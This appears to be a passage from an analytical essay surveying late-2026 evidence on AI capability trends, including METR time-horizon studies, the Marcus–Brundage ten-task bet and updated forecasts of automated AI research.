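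The exact number of hours is less reliable than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

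Above all, these tasks have clear instructions and automatic marking. METR's November update also included work that calls for judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

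Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes how Epoch AI tried those two models and four others on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it sets for employees. This is some evidence against the engineering claim, because these were finished products doing ordinary work, but the claim is about what further engineering will achieve. For the reinforcement claim, the important comparison is between how fast models improve on tasks that a program can mark and how fast they improve on tasks that it can't. METR has a good estimate only for the first kind. Developers also rarely say which tasks they trained on, so outsiders can't tell how much of the progress on tasks that need judgement came from better generalisation and how much from training on such tasks.

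### Ten tasks for a bet

In December 2024 Marcus bet Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten tasks they had chosen by the end of 2027. They agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI succeeds, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it doesn't. At those odds, Brundage would need to be more than about 91% confident of winning to expect to give less than Marcus.

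A panel of judges will decide. This is how the tasks stand in early December 2026, on indirect evidence:

| Task | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | GPT-5 earned 4 of 10 points for visual processing; newer models see better | Open |
| Answer subtle questions about a new novel | GPT-5 earned full marks for reading and writing | Probably within reach |
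| Write newspaper-quality obituaries with nothing invented | GPT-5 often invented facts when it could not search | Open |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Astra played unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games efficiently, but those are small | Partly met |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Software can check that a case exists, but not that a brief persuades | Probably within reach |
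| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description | Agents have written browsers and compilers, with faults | Close, except for "bug-free" |
| Write a Pulitzer-calibre book | No convincing example | Not met |
| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay | No convincing example | Not met |
| Make a paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discovery | Millennium Prize problems solved | Arguable |
| Turn published proofs into a form that software can check | Nearly half of OpenAI's papers had such code | Probably within reach |

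The two literary tasks may decide the bet. If AI fails both, Brundage needs all the other eight, including the scientific discovery. A judge could reasonably accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as that discovery because it is as important as anything that wins a Nobel Prize, or reject it because it answers a question within an existing paradigm. The proofs task is clearer, since the judges would look for success on all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

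The bet's rules closely match the engineering claim. They allow some tailoring to each task, using about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but rule out ten completely separate systems. They also exclude physical tasks, so a win for Brundage would not answer LeCun's objection. The judges consider only what a system can do, so a system that depended on a new and secret training method could still win Brundage the bet.

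### Forecasts in late 2026

Several well-known forecasters shortened their timelines in November. On the 10th the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters who wrote it now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, even the one with the shortest timeline gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

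Patel followed three days later. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. He had long stressed that models can't learn on the job, and he still thinks they are worse than people at almost everything. But he changed his view of AI research, which he now thinks resembles the parts of mathematics that AI does best. Mathematicians want understanding, so a proof without new concepts can disappoint them, whereas a laboratory mostly wants a method that trains a better model, whether or not anyone understands it.

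Patel thinks that scaling need only produce a good AI researcher, which will then find whatever else is missing, a position that none of the three claims quite captures. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project makes a similar argument in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He expects weaknesses such as models' need for large amounts of data to "melt away" once AI research is fully automated. Someone could therefore agree with Sutskever that existing models generalise badly and still expect superintelligence within two years.

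Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a score that a system can improve without cheating. Patel answers that AI research already has such scores, including the loss on unseen text and the speed at which a system masters a new video game. He adds that good learning methods tend to spread, as the transformer did from translation to almost everything else. METR's test-design task is relevant because inventing a good measure of ability is the kind of work Wu means. The models' poor results on it support her for now, but their improvement over a year gives Patel some grounds for hope.

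The best evidence that AI research is speeding up is METR's investigation at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own work accounts for most of the increase. But because of Anthropic's redactions, readers of METR's report can't judge how much of the increase came from AI doing more of the work, from more compute or from a new idea. METR separately evaluated a September snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

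Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that he now thinks full automation of AI research is much closer than he had believed, but he has become only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating without more chips. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power already holds everything back, but the shortage could still do so later. Some new algorithms may also show their value only in training runs larger than any so far.

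Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the evidence for such a runaway process is too weak. He gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, compared with Kokotajlo's more than 50%, and his median date for the full automation of work is 2040. His view still differs greatly from the old scepticism about scaling. He expects that during 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Beating the games would be a fair test of Sutskever's complaint if the AI learned each one from a few hours of play, and folding the laundry would be a small test of LeCun's.
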